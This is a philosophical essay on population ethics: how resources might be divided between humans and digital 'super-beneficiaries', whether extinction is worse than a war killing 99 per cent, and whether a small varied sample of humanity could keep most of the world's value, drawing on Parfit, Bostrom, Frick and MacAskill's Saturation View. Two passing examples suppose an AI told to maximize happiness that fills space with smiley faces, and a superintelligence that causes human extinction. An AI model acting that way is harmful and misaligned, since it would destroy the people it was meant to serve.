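Suppose the world has reached Hong's ideal split, and the human share is a valley where 1,000 people live with 10 units of welfare each. Administrators could painlessly kill all of them and use the same resources to create 1,000 other humans with 11 units each. The human group's total would rise from 10,000 to 11,000. The super-beneficiaries would be unaffected, and no group would disappear, so Hong's theory would count this as an improvement.

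The replacement would be an improvement even if we measured welfare within the group by ordinary prioritarianism, because each new person would be happier than the person they replaced. Hong's theory forbids replacing humanity with other beings, but not replacing existing humans with happier ones. To forbid what the administrators plan, we would need a constraint against killing or a claim that belongs to each person. Either would be a good addition, but the people in the valley would then be protected by that addition rather than by Hong's theory.

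Barnett calls everyone now alive "shumanity" and uses "humanity" for a group that also includes our future children. Each generation of shumanity eventually dies, but humanity continues, so people can care about humanity's future without expecting to be in it. You could also be assured that humanity will continue and still not know whether anyone will let you live out your life.

A compromise over resources could also leave some humans unprotected. If humans receive 0.01 per cent of an enormous economy, they may be a hundred times richer on average than we are. But if one family owns that whole share, everyone else could starve even though the super-beneficiaries kept to the agreement.

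### Keeping the Earth

Whether a small share could support everyone alive depends on what it is a share of. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, and 0.01 per cent of that is slightly larger than Northern Ireland. Eight billion people couldn't live there, let alone grow their food. But the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so 0.01 per cent of the Sun's output is around 200,000 times the energy the planet gets now.

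*Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022) proposes dividing resources by place instead of by percentage. We would keep the Earth and some of the space around it for humans and other existing life. Everywhere else, future technology could rearrange matter to produce as much moral value as possible, for instance by turning planets into giant happy minds. Bostrom had earlier suggested reserving our whole galaxy.

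Letting humans keep the solar system would take very little from the beings that benefit more. The Milky Way has between 100 billion and a trillion stars, and there are at least 100 billion galaxies. Keeping the solar system would use at most one hundred-billionth of the stars in our galaxy, and nobody would have to leave home. We could keep the entire Milky Way and still leave them almost everything, provided that many other galaxies are within reach.

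Baum and Owe defend the proposal partly as a compromise between preserving what exists and replacing it with something better. It could also prevent a war between people who disagree about which to choose. And if an attempt to improve the universe went wrong, for example because a machine told to maximize happiness filled space with smiley faces, the Earth would still be there.

Baum and Owe admit that someone who always wants the best outcome could object to keeping even one planet in its present state. If it is better to turn a desert into a forest, it may be better to turn the Earth into something else. They completely reject favouring humans because of their species, so they can't answer that humans come first. They reply that preserving existing life may have a value of its own, which could outweigh the gain on Earth but not on lifeless planets. They find the case for their proposal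 strong but not definitive. In *Publications*, his list of papers, Baum calls the final version, published in 2026, "a rough proposal".

If preservation has real value, it shouldn't apply only to us. Baum and Owe would consider similar reserves on any other inhabited planets. They also imagine that the beings who replace the nearest lifeless planets later discover something even better. Those beings could keep their own region and let the improvements begin further out, which would protect each generation of super-beneficiaries from the next, as we were protected from the first.

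The proposal would require humans to give up expanding into the rest of space. It could also fail in the early years, when digital minds and humans might both depend on the Earth's land and power stations. An agreement to divide distant galaxies wouldn't help someone who couldn't afford electricity because computers were using it all.

If humans kept the whole planet, there would be enough for everyone alive, because we already live on it. But Baum and Owe deliberately leave open both what should happen on Earth and where its boundary should be, so people inside the boundary could still let others there go hungry.

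## A war that leaves one per cent alive: humanity's survival and its members' survival

Reserving the Earth for humans would help humanity survive, but it wouldn't guarantee anything to individual people. The difference between protecting humanity and protecting its members matters most in a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone but leaves enough survivors to start again.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares three outcomes:

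1. Peace
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the people now alive
3. A nuclear war that kills all of them

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because civilization can recover only if someone survives. He thought most people would take the opposite view, which is natural if we count deaths. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and the second would kill only 80 million more.

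He pointed out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization is only a few thousand years old. If civilization's possible history were a day, the part so far would have taken a fraction of a second. The 80 million survivors could be the ancestors of nearly everyone who will ever live.

Parfit thought two groups would agree with him that human extinction would be much worse than a war that killed 99 per cent of people. Classical utilitarians would object that extinction prevents the happiness of all future people. Others care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and they expect the greatest achievements to come in future centuries. Both groups could think that most of what matters would survive such a war.

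### How the future can outweigh the present

If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) future lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers this a conservative estimate of what we could lose. In a passage Thorstad quotes in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. By the same arithmetic, raising humanity's chance of survival by one in a million is worth 10¹⁶ ÷ 10⁶ = 10¹⁰ expected lives, or ten billion, which is more than the number of people now alive.

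Giving priority to humanity's survival can favour a small subset of people. Suppose a government can either buy a vaccine that will certainly save a billion people or build a refuge for 50,000 that raises humanity's chance of survival by one in a million. The refuge seems ten times as good, even though choosing it means the billion people will die and it will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives.

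The same reasoning can support killing. Suppose a ruler can remove a risk of extinction only by killing 99 per cent of humanity, and the survivors are sure to recover. If we count each death as the loss of one life, killing 7.92 billion people has the better expected outcome whenever the risk is above 7.92 billion ÷ 10¹⁶, or about one in 1.3 million.

A constraint on killing would forbid this, but perhaps not at every level of risk. At the hundred-to-one ratio suggested for the airliner, the ruler may kill 7.92 billion people to save more than 792 billion. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a risk of about one in 12,600 would be enough to permit the killing. But this counts ensuring that future people exist as saving them. Someone who accepts a threshold can reply that only people who will exist anyway can need saving.

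### What the calculation assumes

The case for the refuge relies on several premises:

1. Adding people with good lives makes the world better.
2. Future lives will be good enough, on the whole, to count in favour of survival.
3. Enough future lives can outweigh the deaths of people alive now.
4. A tiny chance of an enormous benefit is worth the size of the benefit multiplied by the chance.
5. If humanity survives the present danger, it will probably last for a very long time.

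People with a strong person-affecting view reject the first premise. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, so extinction isn't worse for them. On this view, the war that kills everyone is worse than the war with survivors mainly because it kills 80 million more people, and the difference between peace and the war with survivors is larger. The view is attractive because it prevents the interests of future people from outweighing those of existing people, but it has trouble explaining why it would be wrong to create children who would only suffer.

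A weak person-affecting view offers much less protection. If we count existing people's losses twice, the 7.92 billion deaths are equivalent to 15.84 billion lost lives, which is still tiny compared with 10¹⁶.

We can also doubt the fifth premise. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 80 experts on extinction gave a median estimate of 6 per cent for the chance that humanity dies out this century. If the risk stayed that high, humanity could expect to last only about 16 more centuries. With a billion people per century, that is 16 billion lives, and raising our chance of surviving this century by one in a million would save about 16,000 of them in expectation. The vaccine would then be far better than the refuge. Keeping the figure of ten billion requires arguing that the risk will fall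 to almost nothing once the present danger has passed. That could happen, but it is a large assumption to make when a billion lives depend on it.

Parfit's comparison also assumes that the survivors recover. Suppose that peace would lead to a long future, and that after a war with survivors there is a chance *p* of reaching the same future. If that future is so valuable that we can ignore the present deaths, we lose 1 − *p* of its expected value in the war with survivors, and the remaining *p* if the survivors are killed too. The difference between the two wars is therefore greater than the difference between peace and the war with survivors only if *p* is above one half. For it to be at least ten times as great, *p* must be at least 10/11, about 91 per cent.

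Alexandrie and Eden point out in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective* that recovery depends on how many children the survivors choose to have, which depends on economic and social conditions. If each generation of the 80 million were 10 per cent larger than the last, the population would return to eight billion in roughly 1,500 years, whereas if each were 10 per cent smaller, fewer than a thousand people would be left after about 3,200 years. If the population stayed at 80 million, with lives as good as ours, the future would have 99 per cent fewer people than it would have had without the war. On the total view, the difference between peace and that war would then be larger than the difference between that war and extinction.

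These doubts make the future a less reliable reason for sacrificing the present, but they don't show that extinction adds nothing to the loss. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even someone who is sure humanity's survival is good may need to know how good it is before deciding how much priority to give it.

### Going extinct and being extinct

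*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Its example is an AI that kills everyone, but a war raises the same questions. Nearly everybody agrees that the process would be terrible if it involved suffering and early deaths, but people disagree about whether it would also matter that no people existed afterwards.

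On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and deaths that bring it about, so a war that kills everyone is the worst possible war only because it has the most victims. If everyone freely decided not to have children and humanity ended without anyone suffering, nothing bad would have happened on these views. Torres mostly agrees with them. A similar conclusion about right and wrong follows from a version of contractualism, because people who never exist can't object to a principle that allows extinction.

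On further-loss views, extinction is bad for additional reasons, such as the loss of future happiness or of unfinished projects like a complete science of the universe. Both of Parfit's groups hold views of this kind. Sidgwick thought it would be a terrible crime if everyone refused to have children, although he saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy.

People with pro-extinction views think it would be better if there were no more people, for instance because human life contains too much suffering or because we destroy the natural world. They don't usually support nuclear war. The South African philosopher David Benatar, who thinks being born is always a harm, would accept extinction through people choosing not to have children, but not through killing. Still, someone with a pro-extinction view could think that the 80 million survivors and all their descendants made the aftermath of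 the war worse.

The choice between these views can determine whom we should save. Imagine that a cloud of poison has killed almost everyone, and there is time to protect only one of two places. One is a city of two million people who are all too old to have children. The other is a valley with 20,000 people of all ages. On an equivalence view, we should normally protect the city, for the same reason we should save five strangers rather than one. On most further-loss views, we should protect the valley, because its people can have descendants and so keep humanity going. People who hold these views can still believe that an old person's life is worth just as much in itself.

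Equivalence theorists still have a reason to consider the war without survivors somewhat worse than its death toll alone would make it. Torres argues that people who knew they were living through the end of humanity might suffer in a way that victims of other disasters don't, since they could no longer comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world. But this reason disappears if everyone dies at once, and it could hardly make the difference between the two wars larger than the difference between peace and the war with survivors.

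### Testing Parfit's prediction

Parfit predicted what most people would think but did not survey them. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, surveyed about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States about extinction. In the main experiments, participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers chose 80 per cent rather than 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they saw a greater difference between the two catastrophes than between no catastrophe and the 80 per cent catastrophe.

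Some participants saw a different version of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth described a very long future without war, crime or depression, which humanity would reach even after losing 80 per cent of its members. The shares who found extinction uniquely bad were:

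| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

So Parfit was right about most people, at least when they get no further information. Schubert and colleagues think participants focus on the victims and neglect the future. The zebra version supports this, since people probably feel less strongly about dead zebras. The sterilization evidence is weaker, because the effect was clear in Britain but not statistically significant in the United States. Half of the British participants who read the reminder still thought the larger difference was between no catastrophe and losing 80 per cent, so neglect of the future can't be the whole explanation.

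The description of a utopia had by far the largest effect. It more than tripled the share among both the British and American public, which suggests many people care about the future if they believe it will be good. But participants given this version also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the plain version didn't mention. Some of them may have been thinking more about that loss than about happy descendants.

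The researchers put the plain question and the utopian one to 71 people who considered reducing risks to humanity's future the most important cause. Among those who gave the expected ranking, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version and 95 per cent in the utopian one. The answers therefore reflect a real difference in outlook, but they don't show who is right. In a blog post about the experiments, Schubert suggests that the public's views may be unstable because most people haven't thought much about the subject. A moral realist should therefore be careful about using the majority's first answer as evidence against Parfit.

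The original team ran the American and student replications itself, and no independent team seems to have repeated the three-way comparison. Coleman and colleagues, who include one member of the original team, repeated only the simpler question of whether extinction would be bad. Between 66 and 70 per cent of their American and Chinese participants said it would, compared with 78 per cent of Americans in the 2019 paper. In one of the American samples, the most strongly endorsed reasons included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. So ordinary people can have further-loss reasons for wanting to avoid extinction. But the median participant in that sample thought the chance of extinction this century would have to reach 30 per cent before preventing it became society's top priority. Someone who accepted Bostrom's calculation would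 set an enormously lower threshold.

### Valuing humanity for its own sake

We can care about humanity's survival without adding up future lives. Johann Frick, who devised the example of the two vaccines, thinks humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not only for what it does for anyone. He points to our capacity for language and rational thought, our responsiveness to moral reasons, our art and science, and our sense of history. The right response to such value is to cherish and protect humanity, which doesn't require creating as many people as possible.

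If 10¹⁶ people lived at the same time on many planets and then all died out, their total happiness could be as large as if they had lived one generation after another for a billion years. People who care only about the number of happy lives therefore have trouble explaining why the long history would be better. Frick can explain it, since he wants humanity to continue and not just to be numerous.

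In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns objects that Frick's argument confuses humanity with individual humans. We can protect the Great Sphinx of Giza without building more sphinxes, but we can't protect humanity without creating more humans, because humans die. Respecting the value of humans seems to allow extinction if it doesn't commit us to creating more of them. She suggests that humanity is more like a forest, which will disappear unless someone plants new trees.

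The comparison with a forest gives Frick a good reply. Someone who loves a forest has a reason to plant enough trees to keep it going, but no reason to cover the whole country with them. Similarly, valuing humanity can give us a reason to have some children without giving us a reason to have as many as we can.

But a forester can also cut down most of the trees if the forest will grow back. Similarly, if only humanity's value mattered, the deaths of 99 per cent of people might be a temporary setback. Frick's account therefore needs a separate reason to protect each person, and he is free to add one. Unlike a felled tree, each of the 7.92 billion people who die in the war has a complaint, because each has lost their life.

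Frick also thinks we have reason to ensure that humanity flourishes, not that it "grimly soldiers on". Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can meet their physical needs and have children but can't rebuild the population. A total utilitarian would consider this slightly better than extinction if their lives were good. Most of us would see little point in calling it humanity's survival. She also imagines a virus that leaves people alive but destroys their ability to reason, and a world where everyone's life is wretched. In both cases many humans are alive, but most of what Frick values is gone.

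If only the capacities mattered, humanity could survive without any humans. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include machines. Finneron-Burns disagrees, partly because it may matter to us that members of our own species are the ones thinking, making art and flourishing. She defines humanity as human beings with reason, culture and flourishing lives, so humanity would not survive if only machines or the last couple remained.

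### How many survivors would be enough

Biologists use the term "minimum viable population" for the smallest population that is likely to last. Estimates for humans vary widely because researchers have asked different questions. The astrophysicist Frédéric Marin calculated that a crew of 98 could sustain itself on a voyage of many generations to another star. He told Euronews (2018) that the same number of survivors could have enough genetic diversity to rebuild humanity after a catastrophe. But according to Live Science, his crew would consist of 49 unrelated breeding pairs, and somebody would have to control who had children with whom. Survivors of a nuclear war are unlikely to meet either condition. A follow-up study by Marin's team suggested that 500 would be safer.

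The anthropologist Cameron Smith estimated that a similar voyage would need 14,000 people. He objects that a minimum based only on genetics ignores real-world problems. His higher figure seems a better guide to a disaster, because survivors can expect more bad luck.

Conservationists use estimates of minimum population size that apply to many species. Under the 50/500 rule, described in The Conversation, a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid harm from inbreeding, and a larger one to keep its ability to adapt. Effective size depends on how many individuals pass on their genes, so the total population usually has to be larger. American Scientist's *A Magic Number?* reports an estimate that a species needs about 5,000 adults to last the normal one to ten million years. For humans, Torres gives a range of 150 to 40,000.

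The Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* describes genetic evidence that our ancestors had an effective population of only about 1,280 between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. Some scientists are sceptical, and one lucky escape wouldn't show that such a small population is safe.

Even the highest of these estimates is one two-thousandth of the 80 million who survive Parfit's war. If the survivors are healthy and can reach each other, there should be enough of them for a recovery. But a population can be large enough to avoid inbreeding and still be too small to support a university, an orchestra or a factory that makes antibiotics. Achieving the kind of value Frick describes therefore takes more people than keeping the species viable, or at least enough people to grow into a larger society. It might also depend on who survives, since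 variety among a few thousand people could matter for more than genetic reasons.

Humanity's survival gives us no reason to save more people than it requires, whatever that number is. The valley's 20,000 people are more than Smith's estimate and fewer than Torres's highest. If they are too few, protecting them instead of the city leads to nearly two million more deaths and only delays extinction. On the total view, with 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, it would still be right to abandon the city if the valley had more than about a one-in-five-billion chance of restoring humanity. Frick isn't committed to that calculation, because he doesn't measure humanity's value by adding up lives, but he would still have to decide how much of a chance justifies leaving the city to die. Finneron-Burns recognizes that what is good for humanity can be bad for its members, and she isn't sure whether humanity's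 value could ever outweigh their suffering.

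## Keeping a representative sample of humanity

A few thousand survivors might be enough to continue the species, but they could all come from one valley and speak one language. Someone who values humanity's variety would want the survivors to include people from every culture and with every kind of talent and temperament. Such a group could still be tiny compared with the eight billion people now alive.

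For such a sample to be enough, four things would have to be true:

1. It matters that every kind of person or life exists, but not which particular people exist.
2. Once a kind has a few members, more of them add little.
3. The sample contains every kind worth keeping.
4. The people we leave out have no claim that forbids us to leave them out.

On the average view, only the sample's average welfare would matter, so we could skip the first two, but that view has serious problems.

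The third condition is hard to meet by random sampling. Suppose we pick 1 per cent of humanity at random. If a language has fifty speakers, the chance that we miss all of them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. To be sure of keeping every kind, we would have to favour members of rare kinds.

### Noah's Ark

Conservationists have a similar problem with animals, since they can't afford to protect every species. The American economist Martin Weitzman worked out a method for choosing. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, imagines that Noah's ark is too small for every species. Boarding a species uses up some of the available space and improves its chance of surviving the flood. Noah gives each species a score and boards them from the highest score down until the ark is full. Courtois, Figuières and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation priorities when species interact*, write the score as:

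R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

D measures how distinctive the species is, for example by how distant its nearest living relative is. U is whatever else people value about it, such as its beauty or milk. ΔP is how much a project would increase the species' chance of survival, and C is the project's cost.

Suppose a frog with no close relatives has a D of 8 and a U of 1, and £1 million would raise its chance of survival by 0.3. Its score is 9 × 0.3 / 1, or 2.7. A much-loved bear has a D of 4 and a U of 10, but it would take £7 million to raise its chance by 0.1. Its score is 14 × 0.1 / 7, or 0.2, so Noah should board the frog first.

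*Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019), a Marginal Revolution blog post, explains that the best policy in Weitzman's model always gives a favoured group of species as much protection as possible and sacrifices the rest. If one species has a 99 per cent chance of survival and another has a 1 per cent chance, and we can raise either by one percentage point for the same cost, we should normally help the safer one.

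To see why, suppose each species has 100 genes of its own and the two share another 100. Making the safer species certain to survive saves, on average, 1 of its own genes and 0.99 of a shared gene, because the other species will probably die out. Helping the endangered species saves 1 of its own genes but only 0.01 of a shared gene, because the safer species will almost certainly preserve the shared genes anyway. Noah therefore saves 1.99 genes by helping the safer species and 1.01 by helping the endangered one.

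The score is an approximation that ignores how species affect each other, so Courtois and colleagues extend it to include these effects. Suppose that any increase in a prey animal's chance of survival raises its predator's chance by half as much, while any increase in the predator's chance lowers the prey's by a fifth as much. If protecting either one costs the same and has the same direct effect, Noah should protect the prey first unless the predator is worth more than 2.4 times as much, because saving the prey also helps to save the predator. Anyone choosing a sample of humanity would also have to consider how people depend on each other, as a violinist depends on farmers for food.

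Weitzman did not propose ranking people, and doing so would be horrible. An identical twin would score lower than an only child because her sister has the same genes, and someone who was no use to anybody would score lower still. The method makes more sense for species because a species can survive when most of its members die, while a person can't survive through someone similar.

### Why variety might matter in itself

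Someone could accept this about individual people and still think the world as a whole is better if it contains many kinds of lives. The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, has developed a theory based on this idea with Christian Tarsney, who helped trace the Egyptian objection to its source.

Forethought's *The Saturation View*, a draft MacAskill published in April 2026, starts by comparing two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people have excellent lives, and hardly any two are alike. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but all are exact copies of the happiest person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, although its total and average welfare are lower.

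Most axiologies imply that Homogeneity is better. Imagine a sailor with a welfare of 10, a cellist with 9 and a gardener with 8:

1. If the cellist and the gardener each rise to 10 while keeping their ways of life, the world improves, because two people gain and nobody loses.
2. If we compare this world with one that contains three identical sailors at 10, the levels of welfare are the same, so the two worlds are equally good.
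3. So three identical sailors are better than the original three people.

MacAskill would accept the first step, because it doesn't reduce variety, but he rejects the second. Two worlds can have the same levels of welfare but differ in how varied their lives are. This difference could matter in practice if people can create digital minds, because the best future on the total view might then contain endless copies of whichever mind turns resources into welfare most efficiently.

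The Forethought draft argues for the value of variety partly from what we would want within one very long life. Most of us would choose many different wonderful experiences over repeating the best one forever, even if we could never get bored. MacAskill adds that the first *David* seems more valuable than the thousandth replica, and that reaching the South Pole first seems a greater achievement than reaching it after a thousand others.

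One could reply that we value variety because it is useful. People with different talents learn from each other, and if we aren't sure what makes a life good, it is prudent to have several kinds. MacAskill accepts both points but doesn't think they fully explain why Homogeneity seems worse. It is hard to be sure, because repetition has nearly always been boring or risky in our experience, and we may not be able to ignore that when we imagine a case where it is neither. But even someone who shares his reaction can question how much welfare we should give up for variety.

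### How the Saturation View works

On the Saturation View, similar lives add less and less to the value of the world. MacAskill compares it to lighting a colour wheel with thousands of tiny lamps. The first lamp that we point at a patch of blue makes it much brighter, but the thousandth makes little difference, and meanwhile the red side may still be dark. The calculation works like this:

1. Imagine a map of every possible type of life, with similar types close together. A life's type includes its character and contents, but not how high its welfare is.
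2. Each life adds its welfare to its own place on the map and, more weakly, to places nearby.
3. A "saturation function" turns the amount of welfare at each place into value. It rises more and more slowly and never reaches its upper limit.
4. The value of the world is the sum of these values across the map, minus a similar sum for suffering.

The positive part is the integral of C(s) × φ(I(s)) over the whole map, where I(s) is the welfare that reaches a place s, φ is the saturation function, and C(s) is the most value that place can have. The basic units could be experiences instead of lives, and MacAskill prefers experiences.

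The Forethought draft illustrates this with a three-by-three map of squares. The central square is for lives with almost no welfare. A life in any other square spreads its welfare equally over that square and every square touching it, including diagonally. The saturation function is x/(x + 1), so each square's value approaches 1 but never reaches it.

Suppose we have 600 units of welfare to distribute. In a uniform world, we put them all in the middle square of one side, and they reach six squares, which get 100 units each. Each of those six is then worth 100/101, and the world is worth about 5.94. In a varied world, we divide them equally among the eight outer squares, so they reach all nine, and the world is worth about 8.85. However much welfare we add, the uniform world's value stays below 6, while the varied world's value can get as close as we like to 9.

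The limit also lets the view avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because lives barely worth living can light up only a small part of the map. MacAskill says he chose some of these features because they produce a plausible theory, and that we shouldn't read much metaphysics into them.

An upper limit on value also means that a tiny chance of an enormous future can't outweigh everything else. If a guaranteed outcome has 1 per cent of the greatest possible value, a gamble that otherwise gives us nothing must have more than a 1 per cent chance of success to be better. How much the limit helps the billion people who need a vaccine, when the government would prefer to build a refuge, depends on what fraction of the maximum their lives are worth. If that fraction is minute, the limit helps them very little.

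### A sample of forty people

MacAskill doesn't apply his view to samples, but a much simpler example than his can show what it would imply about them. Suppose there are four types of people, with 1,000 people of each type. Each person has 1 unit of future welfare, and no type is similar enough to another to affect its value. We can ignore everyone who lived before them.

If the saturation function is x/(x + 1), each type is worth 1,000/1,001, and the world is worth just under 4. If only ten people of each type survive, each type is worth 10/11, and the world is worth about 3.64. Forty people therefore preserve about 91 per cent of the value of 4,000. Even four people, one of each type, would preserve about half of it.

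If the function is instead x/(x + 10¹²), a type needs a trillion units of welfare to get halfway to its limit. A population with only 1,000 people of each type is so far from the limit that value rises almost exactly in proportion to the number of people. Keeping ten of each type therefore preserves only about 1 per cent of the value.

| Who survives | Share of the people | Value kept with x/(x + 1) | Value kept with x/(x + 10¹²) |
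|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people of each type | 1% | 91% | 1% |
| All 1,000 people of one type | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under the first function, forty people of different types are far better than 1,000 of the same type, but under the second, the 1,000 are twenty-five times as good as the forty. Variety has some value under both functions, so valuing it isn't enough to make a sample acceptable. Extra people of a type must also add very little value even when there are only a thousand of that type.

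MacAskill's default assumptions are much closer to the second function. One of them, "soft saturation", is that value rises almost in proportion to welfare until a very large number of similar lives exist. The Forethought draft suggests it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get more than halfway to a type's limit. It also offers a different curve, x/(1 + xᵏ)^(1/k), which stays almost straight for longer. If k is 10, the curve is only about one part in 10,000 below a straight line when it is halfway to the limit.

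The other assumption, "tiny reach", is that each life affects only a very small part of the map. MacAskill thinks getting close to the best possible world would require trillions of trillions of different kinds of life or experience, so four types are far too few for a realistic example. Most real people would be on separate parts of the map, so one person's welfare wouldn't reduce the value of another's.

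With these assumptions, the Saturation View ranks outcomes much as the total view does in a world like ours. If each of the eight billion of us had 1 unit of welfare and it took a trillion units to get halfway to the limit, keeping 1 per cent of us would preserve only about 1.01 per cent of the value, even if we were all the same type.

A small sample could preserve most of the value if the population were far larger. If there were 10¹⁵ people of each type, keeping 1 per cent would again preserve about 91 per cent of the value under the second function. But that sample would contain ten trillion people of each type, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today. The view therefore doesn't imply that most of humanity is superfluous now, though it might one day give us a reason not to create another trillion copies of the same digital mind.

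MacAskill has good reasons for these assumptions, but he can't prove them. They fit the judgment that two very happy copies are much better than one, and they imply that the lives of ancient Egyptians shouldn't affect our choices unless an enormous number of them lived very much as we do. Someone who thought that ten people of a kind were nearly as good as a thousand could use the same framework with a different function. The theory therefore can't settle whether a sample is enough, because we need an opinion about that before we can choose the function.

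### Does variety benefit anyone?

In a follow-up post, also titled *The Saturation View*, MacAskill answered some of the draft's critics. He reports that the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. Suppose a hundred people live on separate islands and never hear of each other. All of them could sail, with a welfare of 10 each, or fifty could play the cello instead, with a welfare of 9.9 each. If variety matters enough, the second world is better, although the cellists are slightly worse off and the sailors gain nothing.

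MacAskill replies that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not about what is better for each person. If an outcome could be better only when someone gains, great art and untouched forests would have no value of their own, though many people think they have it. But his reply conflicts with the strong Pareto principle, which counted heavily against the momentary average view. MacAskill can restrict the principle to worlds with the same people and the same types of lives, which is much less damaging than giving it up altogether.

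His other reply returns to variety within a life. If you listen to music today when you could have repeated your best ever experience, today is a little worse than it might have been, but your life as a whole may be richer. He suggests that we might think of everybody as living parts of one life. Critics of aggregation would object that the person who has a slightly worse day also has the richer life, but the cellist gets nothing in return for the sailing she missed.

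The objection is even more serious for a sample. If 3,960 people die and 40 survive, each of the dead has lost everything, and the survival of similar people does not make up for that loss, even if the world has kept most of its value.

### Unusual people

In the follow-up post, MacAskill also discusses a commenter's worry about inequality. If a billion people all have similar, moderately good lives, the best use of extra money might be to make one of them a wealthy tycoon, because there are no tycoons yet. MacAskill accepts that this can happen, but welfare isn't part of a life's type, so making someone richer or happier adds variety only if it also changes what kind of life they live. If the amount of variety stays the same, inequality never makes the world better.

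The view can still favour people simply because they are unusual. Suppose a population contains 1,000 office workers of one type and a single hermit of another, each with a welfare of 1, and the function is x/(x + 1). Adding one unit of welfare to the office workers raises the value of the world by about a millionth. Giving it to the hermit raises the value by one-sixth, about 167,000 times as much.

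The same numbers have an appalling implication in an emergency where we can save either the hermit or 999 of the office workers. The world loses 0.5 in value if the hermit dies and about 0.499 if the 999 die, so on this version of the view, saving the hermit leads to the better outcome. Even Taurek wouldn't have thought it better to save the hermit. With the slower function, the 999 count for almost exactly 999 times as much as the hermit.

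MacAskill wants to avoid favouring people with unusual lives, especially when people with more ordinary lives are worse off. This is a major reason the Forethought draft leans towards treating experiences as the basic units. A hermit and an office worker may both enjoy the smell of coffee or laugh at an old joke, so many of their experiences are close together on the map. The hermit would count for more only when he experienced something rare.

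But counting experiences can also make a small sample look better. Forty people can have most of the kinds of experience that 4,000 people have, even if none of them lives the same life as anyone who died. If similar experiences quickly stopped adding value, we might not even need the rarer types of people. The case for protecting the other 3,960 therefore depends mostly on the assumption that similar experiences keep almost all of their value for a very long time.

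### Repeated suffering

Diminishing value seems less plausible when applied to suffering. Suppose 1,000 prisoners each have a welfare of −1, and the badness of their suffering is x/(x + 1), where x is the total amount of suffering. Releasing 990 of them would remove only about 9 per cent of the badness, for the same reason that ten happy people preserve most of the value of a thousand. It is hard to believe that the ten who remain make the prison nearly as bad as before.

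Suppose someone imprisons another 1,000 people in the same way. Because the suffering of the first 1,000 already counts for almost as much as it can, this makes the world worse by only about 0.0005. Creating one person of a new type with a welfare of 0.001 would make it better by about 0.001, so the two changes together would count as an improvement. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem, and he considers his view's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it.

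A simple solution would be to let only happiness saturate and add up suffering in the ordinary way. But then there would be a limit to how good a world could be, but not to how bad. The Forethought draft points out that we might then have to give up a wonderful future to avoid an extremely small chance of a large enough number of lives only slightly worse than nothing.

MacAskill also finds it somewhat plausible that a hell with many different tortures is worse than one with a single torture repeated, even if the total suffering is about the same. However, one version of his theory treats all suffering as a single type, so changing the kind of torture makes no difference, though additional suffering still counts for less and less.

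His main reply is that every alternative has serious problems too. If there is a limit to how bad the world can be, and we choose by expected value, any theory can make it acceptable to add suffering to a world that may already contain a vast amount. He also thinks the limit is so far away that additional suffering would count for little only among astronomical numbers of near-copies. That makes the problem much less urgent, but a tortured person's pain is just as bad for them whether they are the first victim or the trillionth. It would be odd if their pain mattered less in an objective morality because there were already many other victims.

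### Ranking outcomes and leaving people out

The Saturation View is only an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better, so it doesn't permit killing. MacAskill describes it as being about "the ethics of creating new lives". Killing a thousandth near-copy differs from deciding not to create one because it ends someone's life, even if the two worlds would contain the same number of people from then on.

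On this view, if someone's remaining life would be happy, losing it makes the world at least slightly worse, other things being equal, so the deaths of similar people aren't good in themselves either. This is an advantage over the momentary average view. One version of the theory makes an exception for an infinite world, where part of the map can be completely full, so that another happy life there adds nothing.

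But a small loss is easy to outweigh. With the function x/(x + 1), reducing each of the four types from 1,000 people to ten lowers the value of the world by about 0.36. Creating ten people of a fifth type, with 1 unit each, raises it by about 0.91. So the outcome would be better if 3,960 people died and ten new ones replaced them. Someone who accepted that ranking would need a constraint against killing to explain why nobody may bring the outcome about. With the slower function, the new people make up for only ten of the 3,960 deaths, so the exchange would make the outcome worse.

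### Cherishing particular people

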